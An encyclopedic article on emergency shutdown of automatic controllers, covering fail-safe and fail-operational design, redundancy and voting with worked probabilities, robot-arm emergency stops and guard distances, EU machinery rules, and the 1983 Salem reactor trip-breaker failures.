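# Emergency shutdown of autonomous controllers: redundancy, fallback modes and the limits of switching off

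## What it means to switch off an automatic controller

Emergency shutdown is the rapid, deliberate stopping of a machine or process that has become dangerous. In the simplest case, a worker presses a red button and cuts the current to a motor. Many machines now run under an autonomous controller, a device or program that operates them without a person deciding each action. Examples include flight computers, reactor control systems and the electronics in factory robots and driverless cars. Engineers design most of these controllers to keep working when a part fails, because stopping at the first broken sensor would disrupt a factory and endanger an aircraft. The features that keep them working can also keep a faulty controller running when someone tries to turn it off. Some machines also become dangerous as soon as their controller stops.

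Whether someone can always switch off an automatic controller depends on what "off" means, even though each controller does a single job and its makers have the wiring diagrams. Safety engineers distinguish several meanings of the word.

### Controller, plant and safe state

The general standard for safety electronics is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508. It divides an installation into the "equipment under control", such as a factory machine, a vehicle or a medical device, and the control system, which is "separate and distinct" from it. Engineers often call the equipment under control the plant, even when it is an aircraft. Ladkin (2008) explains in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that the control system takes in signals from the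 process or an operator and sends out signals that make the equipment operate in the desired manner.

Deactivating a controller means ending its influence on the plant by removing its power, its inputs or its authority over the actuators, which are the motors, valves and brakes that move things. When a driver on a motorway touches the brake pedal, this removes the cruise control's authority over the throttle. The cruise control is then fully deactivated, even though it still has power and the car is still travelling at 110 kilometres an hour.

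A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the plant without unacceptable risk. The IEC defines it as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", and notes that the plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on its way out of danger. Robot makers, for example, distinguish a stop that cuts motor power at once from one that first brakes the arm under power. The IEC adds that in some situations a safe state exists only while something continuously controls the equipment, whether briefly or indefinitely, which means that such equipment has no safe "off" position.

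Ladkin criticizes the standard's underlying definitions. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and bases acceptable risk on the current values of society. When Ladkin wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and Germans kept driving, so they evidently accepted the risk. By the standard's definition, German roads were therefore safe. The objection also applies to shutdown, because somebody has to decide beforehand which risks of a stopped machine are tolerable, and that can't be derived from physics. IEC has at least broadened its definition of harm. The first edition of *Functional safety* (1998) counted only harm to people. Ladkin's example was an Airbus A340 that overran the runway at Quito in 2007 and was scrapped. Since nobody was hurt, the overrun was not a hazardous event under that edition. The 2010 edition counts damage to property and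 the environment as harm in its own right, so a shutdown that wrecks the machine is harmful even if nobody is injured.

Any attempt to shut down a controlled machine therefore raises three questions, and the answers can differ:

- Does the stop command reach the machine?
- Does the controller's influence then end?
- Is the plant safe afterwards?

The command travels along a stop path, which is everything between the decision to stop and the physical effect: the sensor or button, the logic, the wiring, and finally a breaker, brake or valve. One stuck part can leave the machine running. Even if the command arrives, automatic control can continue because a second computer takes over from the one that lost power, or because the system enters a fallback mode, a reduced way of operating that starts automatically when the normal mode fails or someone switches it off. After all automatic control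 has ended, the machine can still be rolling, falling or hot. When a driver switches off cruise control, for example, the command arrives and automatic control ends, but the car is still moving.

### A press and an airliner

A mechanical power press stamps parts out of sheet metal. It is in a safe state when its slide, the heavy part that drives the upper tool down, stands still. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Mechanical power presses*, relies on this throughout. A friction brake must engage by itself unless outside power holds it off. On presses with a part-revolution clutch, which can disengage at any point in the stroke, loss of the power or air supply must release the clutch, and the press must not restart when the supply returns until the operator trips it again. A momentary touch on the red stop control overrides every other control, releases the clutch and applies the brake.

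The regulation is stricter where workers put their hands under the tool and depend on electronic safeguards. If a fault occurs inside the control system, the machine must still be able to stop normally, and it must not begin another stroke until someone corrects the fault. A monitor also checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if stopping has become too slow.

Because a press takes time to stop, the rule requires a hand-sensing device to be farther from the tool than a hand can travel while the press comes to rest. The assumed hand speed is 63 inches (1.6 metres) a second, so for a press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the minimum distance is 63 × 0.2 = 12.6 inches, or 32 centimetres.

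Even a machine with no computer can be impossible to switch off for a second or so. On some presses, a full-revolution clutch stays engaged until the crankshaft completes its turn, and a stop command during the stroke has no effect. The regulation bans presence sensors on such machines. If the safeguard is a pair of buttons that start the stroke, they must be far enough from the tool that the operator cannot reach it before the dies close. For a clutch with one engaging point, the rule allows for one and a half revolutions. At one revolution a second and a hand speed of 63 inches a second, the minimum distance is 63 × 1.5 = 94.5 inches, about 2.4 metres.

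Engineers call a design fail-safe if it goes to a safe state when a part or the power fails. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines the term more narrowly, by what happens when a system or component loses its activation energy. *Fail-safe Systems*, from the engineering association IEEE, extends it to any component failure and describes the usual method, "de-energize-to-safe", in which the unpowered state is the safe one. IEEE traces the idea to late nineteenth-century railway signalling, where a broken wire made a signal show "stop".

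An airliner in cruise has no safe unpowered state. If its flight controls lose power, it keeps moving with nobody steering, and the nearest runway may be hours away. IEC's note about safe states that last only under continuous control applies here. The controls must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure. The same aircraft parked at a gate can lose all its electronics without harming anyone. The right design depends more on the plant and what it is doing at the time than on the electronics.

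One design can also be part of the other. A flight computer that detects a fault in itself can fail safe by shutting down while the others keep controlling the aircraft. IEEE lists aircraft flight control among the technologies that fail-safe logic now governs, which is reasonable for the single computer but misleading for the aircraft. Factories do not always stop at the first fault either. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, has a framework for keeping machines running after they detect a fault in a safety function, provided that nobody faces an unacceptable risk.

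No protection system is fail-safe against every failure. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, describes a self-checking design with a second way of switching off. It might tolerate certain failures of its output card, but a failure of its input card would defeat it. There is always some probability of failure on demand, meaning that the stop path does not act when triggered.

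IEC left the fail-safe concept out of the 1998 edition of IEC 61508. The committee thought it useful for simple systems with well-defined ways of failing, but inappropriate for the full range of electronics the standard had to cover. The 2010 edition still does not explicitly use the concept, but it accepts fail-safe principles in designs that meet its other requirements. IEEE describes fail-safe behaviour as a central requirement of IEC 61508, which is hard to reconcile with either edition. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects a third edition in early 2027. IEC's draft of that edition, *Functional safety* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software.

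Instead of using the label, IEC has designers set a target for how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and its standard limits how low that target can be. For a system that acts only occasionally, the limit is an average probability of dangerous failure of 0.00001 per demand. For one in frequent or continuous use, it is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. IEC describes these limits as the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve, and accepts that simple ones may do better.

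### Voting

A stop path can also fail by shutting the machine down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Under the IEC definition reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, a failure that spuriously triggers the safety function is a "safe failure". The term is reasonable for a press but poorly suited to an aircraft, where an unneeded shutdown may be the worst thing the equipment can do.

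Designers reduce both kinds of error with redundancy, which means having more channels than the job needs so that the job still gets done when one fails. They then need a k-out-of-n voting rule, which stops the machine when at least k of the n channels signal a stop. IEC writes one-out-of-two as 1oo2, where either of the two channels can perform the safety function.

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing on demand and a 0.01 probability each month of sending a false stop signal. A channel that sends a false signal stays tripped until the end of the month. The channels fail independently.

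With one-out-of-two voting, the machine fails to stop only if both channels fail. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the probability with a single channel. But either channel can cause a false stop, so the probability of a false stop rises from 0.01 to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 0.02. On these figures, the machine will stop for no reason about once in four years, compared with once in eight years with a single channel.

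Two-out-of-three voting makes both failures to stop and false stops less likely than they are with a single channel. A failure to stop now requires at least two failed channels. Exactly two channels can fail in three ways, or all three can fail, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.0003. A false stop requires at least two false calls, so its probability is the same. Compared with one-out-of-two voting, failures to stop are three times as likely and false stops are nearly seventy times rarer, but the system needs a third channel. This makes two-out-of-three voting attractive where a needless shutdown is expensive.

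All of this rests on the word "independently". Two channels may share a power supply, a flooded cable duct or a programming error, and then a single event disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let 10% of each channel's failures be of this kind. Each channel still fails with probability 0.01, but 0.001 of that now comes from the shared cause and only 0.009 from causes of its own. One-out-of-two voting then fails to stop with probability

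0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

which is about 0.0011, roughly ten times worse than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Voting rule | Fails to stop, independent failures | False stop, independent failures | Fails to stop, 10% of failures common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0011 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 |
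| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| One out of three | 0.000001 | 0.0297 | 0.0010 |

The last column hardly changes between one-out-of-two, two-out-of-three and one-out-of-three. Adding a third channel improves the stop by less than a tenth, but would improve it a hundredfold if the channels failed independently. More channels of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 0.001, because the shared cause disables them all. Three such channels, any one of which can stop the machine, would meet IEC's limit of 0.00001 only if fewer than about one failure in a thousand had a shared cause.

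### Failures that channels share

It is difficult to say how large the common share is in practice. In *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues (2013) call common-cause failure the principal credible threat to the layered protection of nuclear plants. Physical barriers, separation and electrical isolation work well against single failures and their spread, but do little about a mistake in the specification or the software, which can remain undetected in every channel until operating conditions expose it.

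One of the study's examples is the European rocket Ariane 5, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. Two units measured the rocket's motion, one as backup to the other, and both ran the same software. About 37 seconds into the flight, both received the same out-of-range number and shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. Shutting down a unit on an error is sound practice when the other unit still works. With both units off, the rocket had no valid guidance data, so it swerved and broke up.

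The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share a flaw. Wood and colleagues found two schools in aviation. Airbus emphasised different development teams and different software, while Boeing emphasised different hardware and different software tools. They judge diversity a reasonable response, and qualitative evidence suggests that it helps. But they also report, from British nuclear research, that nobody can show with mathematical rigour that deliberately different systems will fail independently, or measure how much a given kind of difference contributes. This makes the 10% the least certain number in the worked example. A designer can get a decent estimate of the 0.01 by testing one channel many times, but has to rely largely on judgement for the common share.

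### Redundancy in the stop path and in the controller

The redundant channels discussed so far are in the stop path, where they make deactivation more reliable, though a common cause can still disable them all at once. Nuclear plants, for instance, put two trip breakers in series so that either can cut the power that holds up the control rods.

Redundancy in the controller makes an attempt to switch it off more likely to fail. Schneider Electric quotes a definition of fault tolerance as the ability to go on performing "a required function in the presence of faults or errors". The required function may be stopping the plant or running it, so the definition covers redundancy in both the stop path and the controller. Suppose a controller has three computers, any one of which can run the plant alone, and each has its own disconnect switch that fails with probability 0.01. All three switches must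 work to deactivate the controller, which happens with probability 0.99³ = 0.970. The attempt therefore fails about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for a controller with a single computer. Two switches in series on each computer would reduce the failure rate to about 0.03%, so redundancy in the stop path can make up for redundancy in the controller. This requires six switches, and the person at the panel has to know that all three computers need disconnecting.

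A single master switch is the obvious way to turn off a press, and US law requires a main disconnect that locks only in the "off" position. On an aircraft, a master switch upstream of all three computers could open by accident and remove all control. If the probability of that over some period is 0.01, and each computer independently has the same probability of failing, the probability that all three computers fail is 0.000001. Adding the switch would make total loss of control ten thousand times more likely and cancel nearly all the benefit of the extra computers. A designer of fail-operational equipment has good reason to leave it out, and the crew then has no single place to turn the controller off.

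Voting inside a controller can also fail, because the majority prevails even when it is wrong. On an Airbus, two sensors that freeze at the same wrong value can outvote a third that is correct. A common-cause failure in a stop path means that a stop command has no effect, while in a controller it can mean that the equipment keeps steering, with full authority, on false information.

A controller that keeps running after a pilot pulls one of its circuit breakers does so because its designers specified that losing one power supply should make no difference, not because it wishes to survive. Whether someone pulls the breaker on purpose or it trips by accident, the effect on the circuit is the same missing voltage, and the controller keeps running.

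## The emergency stop of a factory robot arm

A factory robot arm stands on a fixed base, carries no passengers and, unlike a walking robot, needs no power to balance. Once its motors are off and its brakes are on, it normally stays where it is. Few computer-controlled machines are safer to switch off. Even so, the arm takes time to stop, and it may come to rest while holding a heavy part or pressing someone against a fence.

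### From the button to the brakes

The red mushroom-shaped button contains two switch contacts, each on its own circuit. The contacts are normally closed, so current flows through them while the robot runs. Pressing the button interrupts the current and stops the robot, and so does a cut wire.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, also requires direct opening action and mechanical latching, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition. In direct opening action, the plunger forces the contacts apart rather than relying on a spring, so even welded contacts should open. Latching keeps the button down until someone deliberately releases it.

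Each of the button's two circuits leads to the safety logic, a special relay or programmable controller. Either circuit can stop the robot alone, an arrangement called one-out-of-two voting. The second contact adds little if the first can fail unnoticed, because the button may then depend on a single contact for years. The logic therefore checks that both contacts open together, and blocks a restart if only one does. Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety* (2025) describes another check, which uses test pulses to monitor the button continuously. If a pulse does not come back as expected, a wire has probably shorted, and the logic can stop the robot before anyone needs the button.

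The logic then acts on the drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. A function called "safe torque off" blocks the switching that a drive needs to turn a motor. The robot's controller may still be running and calculating the next movement, but it can no longer control the motors, whatever its software does.

Without motor torque, a moving joint would coast and a raised one would sink. Each joint therefore has a spring-loaded brake that an electromagnet holds open. When the magnet loses current, the springs close the brake.

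### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Motor power while slowing | Motor power at rest | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | Yes |
| 1 | On | Off | Yes |
| 2 | On | On | No |

According to the rule reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, and must override all other functions in every mode. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates category 0 with safe torque off and category 1 with "safe stop 1", in which the drive slows the motor and then removes the torque.

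Under the standard, category 0 is an uncontrolled stop. The term refers only to the motor power. It implies nothing about mechanical or hydraulic brakes, according to a note to the definition that *Stop Categories* reproduces, so an arm in an uncontrolled stop may be braking hard.

Category 0 suits a machine whose brakes can stop it quickly, or one whose powered motors are the danger. Category 1 often suits a heavy, fast arm better because the motors can slow all the joints together and keep the tool near its planned path. Brakes clamp each joint separately and may jolt the load.

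A category 1 stop depends briefly on equipment that may be faulty. A timer that cuts the torque limits the resulting harm but does not prevent it. If the timer acts half a second after the stop command, and a faulty controller keeps moving the tool at 2 metres a second until then, the tool travels another metre before it loses power.

Category 2 is useful when a worker pauses the robot, for example to load a part, and the motors must hold the arm exactly in position. *Stop Category*, by wenglor, restricts it to changes of operating mode and rules it out for shutdown when there is danger.

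### Reset and restart

Releasing the button must not set the arm moving. Under ISO 13850, the stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the place where it was given, and the reset only permits a restart, which takes a further command. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains that the rules on where to put the reset control are meant to prevent anyone from restarting the machine while a person is in the danger zone. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, now requires designers to calculate the distance between the danger zone and the reset button. Previously, it required only that the button be out of reach from inside the zone.

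In his Control Design column, control-systems engineer Jeremy Pollard describes an accident that happened after a successful emergency stop. An outside contractor had programmed the large hydraulic motor of an underground drill with a latched output, a stored "on" command that stayed set when the machine stopped. When the system recovered from the stop, the motor came on without anyone starting it. A hydraulic hose flexed and hit the operator, who was standing where nobody should be while the pump runs.

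Pollard evaluated the system afterwards. His account is an engineer's recollection, not an official accident report, and it gives neither a date nor the operator's injuries. The machine was a drill, but a robot arm's program can contain the same error. A two-channel button would not have helped, because the stop path had worked. The program should have cleared the old command during the stop and then waited for a new one.

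### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard for safety-related controls, grades a safety function from performance level a to e (the most reliable), based on how often it fails dangerously per hour. Designers first work out the level they need from the severity of the possible injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes the 2023 edition as completely revised.

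The level that a design achieves depends partly on its architecture. The standard sorts architectures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have nothing to do with the stop categories:

- In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the stop, though category 1 uses better-proven parts.
- Category 2 adds periodic tests, so a fault can disable the stop until the next test.
- Category 3 uses redundancy so that no single fault disables the stop, but undetected faults can accumulate until they do.
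- Category 4 detects single faults in time and also withstands an accumulation of them.

The other inputs are each channel's mean time to dangerous failure, its diagnostic coverage and the precautions against common-cause failure. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

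If a channel suffers 100 dangerous failures in a billion hours and its coverage is 93%, seven of them remain hidden.

Robot makers apply these rules through ISO 10218, the robot safety standard. The third edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), cites ISO 13849-1:2023 and ISO 13850:2015. It has separate requirements for emergency stops, normal stops and protective stops (those triggered by a safeguard such as a light curtain), and it also covers restart, stopping time and stopping distance. The new edition also divides robots into two classes for functional safety and adds cybersecurity requirements.

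ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine and covers the finished installation in the second part of the standard. For similar reasons, it has dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, because an arm that is harmless when empty may be dangerous when it holds a blade.

### Two processors that check each other

Wen and Tan built their emergency stop with Volvo Group. It was meant for driverless vehicles on enclosed sites such as ports and mines, but they used the machinery standard that also applies to robot arms. They aimed for a category 3 architecture and performance level d.

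The two channels run on different processors on one chip. Channel A uses a ready-made core, and Channel B uses a processor built from programmable logic. The channels also differ in memory, timing and program code. Each reads the button's contacts and decides independently whether to stop the arm.

Every 5 milliseconds, each processor sends the other a 32-bit message containing a sequence number, a changing pattern, its status and a checksum. A frozen message fails the sequence check and a corrupted one fails the checksum. If the processors disagree for 30 milliseconds, or the messages stop for that long, the receiving processor enters an error state. Either processor can request an emergency stop on its own, without waiting for this comparison.

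Each processor also compares two copies of its own safety variables every millisecond, periodically recalculates a checksum of its program, and tests its registers, timer and interrupt controller.

Wen and Tan estimated the diagnostic coverage with the standard's simplified method, which assigns an indicative percentage to each kind of check. They took 99% for the inputs and 99% for the outputs. For the logic they averaged three figures, for the processor, the changing memory and the fixed memory:

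- Channel A: (90 + 90 + 90) ÷ 3 = 90%
- Channel B: (60 + 90 + 90) ÷ 3 = 80%

They then averaged the inputs, logic and outputs:

- Channel A: (99 + 90 + 99) ÷ 3 = 96%
- Channel B: (99 + 80 + 99) ÷ 3 ≈ 93%

Both results are in the standard's "medium" range, from 90% to just under 99%. Combined with the other inputs, they support the claim of performance level d.

Channel B's result is fragile. The prototype has no circuit that reads back what its outputs do, so the 99% for outputs depends entirely on the processors comparing their decisions. If the correct figure were below 91%, Channel B would drop out of the medium range. The thesis also gives two minimums for each check on the logic, 60% and 90%, and Channel B's processor test just meets the lower one.

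The simple average also does not match the definition of diagnostic coverage, which weights failures by how often they occur. If 90% of Channel B's dangerous failures occurred in its logic, its coverage would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 99% ≈ 82%.

Wen and Tan tested the design by disconnecting inputs and injecting faults through software. The other processor detected every mismatch in these tests. But many of the software commands only set the flag that marks a fault as detected. Those tests show that the system reacts correctly after detecting a fault, and give little evidence of what share of real faults it would detect.

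Common-cause failure is again the hardest part to assess. Comparing the processors cannot reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, such as a disturbance in a shared power supply. ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist with a pass mark of 65 points, and the design scored 80. Wen and Tan gave 25 of those points for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they attributed to the intended final product but did not test on the prototype. Without those 25 points, the design would score 55 and fail.

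Individual component failures matter much less here. Wen and Tan calculated a mean time to dangerous failure of 1,863 years for the programmable logic and about 117,000 years for the other side. The standard caps both at 100 years, so neither figure can make up for weak diagnostics.

The prototype only drives indicator lamps and does not yet combine its two channels into one signal that could stop a vehicle. Each channel has a "trip" signal and a "healthy" signal. An emergency stop turns the trip signal on, but an internal fault leaves it off and turns off only the healthy signal. If the stage that combines the channels used only the trip signals, the machine would keep running after both processors had detected internal faults.

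### Stopping distance and the need for guards

An emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", a backup to the primary means of reducing risk. Fences, interlocked gates and light curtains have to protect people who have not noticed the danger.

A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the robot when a person interrupts one. Like the hand sensor on a power press, it needs a minimum distance that depends on the stopping time. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the current edition, published in 2024:

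S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, K the speed of approach and T the total stopping time. T includes the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine needs to come to rest and a tolerance. D_DS allows for how far a person can reach past the curtain before it detects them, and Z adds distance for other factors, such as measurement errors.

Take a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second and a curtain that detects objects at least 30 millimetres wide. A hand can pass some way through before the curtain detects it, for which the usual allowance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. If Z is zero, the distance is

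1,600 × 0.5 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres.

A hand moves faster than a person walks, so designers must first calculate the distance using a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres a second. Pilz explains that they may use the walking speed of 1,600 instead if the result is more than 500 millimetres. Here the result is 2,000 × 0.5 + 128 = 1,128 millimetres, so designers may use the slower speed.

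The 2010 edition grouped the allowances for reaching past the curtain under the letter C. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) explains that the current edition has separate allowances for reaching over, through and under the detection zone, and uses the largest. The 928 millimetres are therefore correct only if reaching through has the largest allowance. DGUV gives a reaching-over distance of up to 250 millimetres for a camera-monitored zone whose top edge is 2,200 millimetres high. If that also applied to this curtain, the separation distance would rise to 1,050 millimetres.

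Every extra tenth of a second in stopping time adds 160 millimetres to the required separation, but detecting smaller objects can matter just as much. DGUV calculates the separation for a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds inside a zone monitored by cameras or laser scanners. A system that reliably detects objects of 70 millimetres needs 1,450 millimetres, because a whole outstretched arm might enter undetected. Detecting objects of 55 millimetres reduces this to 973 millimetres, because the system then detects the upper arm and only the forearm can get through. The reduction of 477 millimetres is almost equal to the 480 millimetres that a person walks while the robot stops.

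An emergency button stops the arm later than the light curtain does, because someone has to notice the danger and press it. If that takes a colleague one second and the arm needs another half second to stop, a person walking towards the arm covers 2.4 metres before it stops. With the light curtain, the same person covers 0.8 metres.

Larger protective zones can also cause more unwanted stops. In the German research that DGUV summarizes, cautious operators kept an extra distance from the zone, while others accepted setting it off if this did not slow production much. DGUV warns that unwanted stops give people an incentive to tamper with the safeguard. Designers therefore try to fit the zone closely around the danger, which reduces these stops without letting anyone get too close.

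### Harm after the power is off

A robot arm that loses power can drop before its brake closes. If a vertical joint loses motor torque and the brake takes 0.1 seconds to close, the joint would drop ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 metres in free fall and reach nearly 1 metre per second before the brake began to slow it. Friction in the gears usually makes the real drop smaller, but a worn brake may let the arm keep sinking. Closing the brake before removing the torque prevents the initial drop, which is another reason to choose a category 1 stop.

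The gripper may also need power to hold its load. A suction cup drops a sheet of glass when its vacuum fails, and an electromagnet drops a steel plate as soon as the current stops. An emergency stop that cut power to every circuit in the robot cell could therefore injure someone. Designers can use a gripper that springs hold closed, or keep the gripper's supply on while cutting power to the joints. The separation distances in ISO 13855 do not address this hazard, because the standard excludes gravity falls from its scope (ISO, 2024).

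The worst case is when the arm has pinned a person against a fence or table. An emergency stop that works as designed cuts off the controller and leaves the brakes holding the arm against the trapped person. Rescuers then have to move the arm without its motors, but releasing a brake may let it sink further onto the person. Switching the motors back on means trusting a controller that may have caused the accident. ISO 10218 sets requirements for moving the arm without drive power, covering both the robot's design and its instruction handbook. Because the emergency stop does not free a trapped person, workers need to know the method before an accident.

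### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop must be available in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The stop controls must also stop connected equipment, such as a conveyor, if its continued operation could be dangerous. Under the Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them".

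The law also requires that when the power or communication network fails, a stop command already given must still take effect, and no moving part or object held by the machine may fall. A stopped part must not drift dangerously out of position. The law exempts machines from having an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

Additional rules apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, whose controllers can change through machine learning after the machines leave the factory. The controller must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable changes in its behaviour. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related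 decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The limit on movement is relatively easy to enforce on a fixed arm. Engineers can fit mechanical end stops, which work whatever the controller has learned, and the safety logic can cut the torque without input from the controller. Enforcement is harder when the safeguard itself uses machine learning, for example in a camera system that detects whether a person is near the arm. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that an independent body must certify any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function.

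The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Some older documents give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected, according to IBF Solutions. The European annex to the 2025 robot standard still refers to the outgoing Directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Under this law, the EU will put its technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them through its general AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do so.

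## The reactor trip that failed twice at Salem in 1983

A nuclear reactor's emergency stop, like the robot arm's, works by cutting a current. In February 1983, this stop failed twice in four days when triggered at unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, even though it had two breakers and needed only one to open. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) presented that May, no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

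### Two breakers and four coils

Salem 1 is a pressurized-water reactor. Pressurized water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive the turbine. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when fully inserted in the core. While the reactor runs, electric drives hold the rods up. A reactor trip, or scram, cuts power to the drives, and the rods fall in. The fuel still gives off heat after a trip, so pumps must keep cooling it.

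A protection system, separate from the controller that regulates the plant, decides when to trip the reactor. It uses several sensors for each important quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, and its logic signals a trip when enough of them, for example two out of three, pass a limit. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis of the two failures, describes two independent trains of equipment, each ending in its own breaker, with the two breakers in series.

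Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil holds a latch in place while current flows. When the current stops, the latch should release a lever that opens the breaker. A trip signal, a broken wire and a failed power supply all stop the current, so the design is fail-safe against loss of power. The shunt coil needs current to open the breaker. Houston (1983) points out in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* that it is therefore not fail-safe, although its supply had battery backup.

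| | Undervoltage coil | Shunt coil |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the breaker when | Its 48-volt supply stops | A 125-volt supply energizes it |
| Effect if its supply fails | Breaker should open | None |
| Automatic trip at Salem in February 1983 | Used | Not used |
| Manual trip | Used | Used |

### The two failures

On 22 February, Salem 1 was starting up and had reached 20% power. During a switch from one electrical source to another, part of the plant lost electricity, including the feedwater control system. The water level in the steam generators began to fall.

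*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) draws on interviews with the operators to reconstruct what happened next. They took about 20 seconds to assess the plant and decided to trip the reactor. At about the same moment, the water level reached its lower limit and the protection system sent a trip signal to both breakers, but neither opened. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip, but the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on first. Even so, the manual trip came only about 3 seconds after the automatic signal.

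The quick response made the failure harder to notice. The operators had meant to trip the reactor by hand, it had tripped, and they cleared the alarm panel without noting what had set off the alarms. Nobody examined the plant computer's printout of the sequence of events closely enough to see that the breakers had not responded to a signal, and the company restarted the reactor.

Three days later the reactor was at 12% power, with the operators controlling the feedwater by hand. The water level again fell to the limit, and again both breakers stayed closed. This time the operators began to assess the plant only when the alarm appeared, and they tripped the reactor about 25 seconds after the signal. They acted on their instrument readings and did not realize for about half an hour that the automatic trip had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to re-examine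 the printout from 22 February and discover the first failure.

The operators had reasons for hesitating. Other alarms nearby had given trouble, so they were used to checking an alarm against other instruments before acting. They also could not tell whether a red light on the protection panel meant that the system had demanded a trip or that the breakers had opened. Dircks judged their response time on 25 February reasonable given their poor training.

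The operators also had some time. In the worst case the NRC staff reviewed, reactor pressure would have stayed within design limits even without a trip, provided that someone shut off the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing feedwater. Both failures happened at low power, and neither damaged the plant.

### Why both breakers stuck

The undervoltage latches had jammed. Dircks concludes that the main cause was wear made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, and also lists dirt, nicked surfaces and more frequent use than the designers intended. Nobody had run a preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since they were installed.

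The physical evidence was poor. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, examined one of the failed attachments and found a bent spring, a missing washer and a badly adjusted screw. It blamed maintenance and ruled out faults in design or manufacture. But the company had already lubricated the part and worked it by hand, which would have removed any sign of excessive friction. The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, found latch surfaces so rough that they appeared never to have been honed. Westinghouse had added hand honing to its manufacturing procedure in 1973, so its workmanship may have contributed to the failure.

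Trip breakers had already failed at the neighbouring reactor, Salem 2. One stuck during a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983, with the reactor at 46% power, one breaker failed to open on a real trip signal, but the other opened and shut the reactor down. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the undervoltage attachments on Salem 1 as well, supervised by a Westinghouse representative. They did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations, and staff classed the job as unrelated to safety in the work orders, so it received no quality review. The equipment list they used for this classification omitted the trip breakers.

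Both Salem 1 breakers worked on 20 February and stuck two days later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that the January repair used an unapproved lubricant, which may have turned sticky. If so, the repair was part of the common cause, because both breakers received the same treatment within weeks of the failure, even though their electrical trains were independent.

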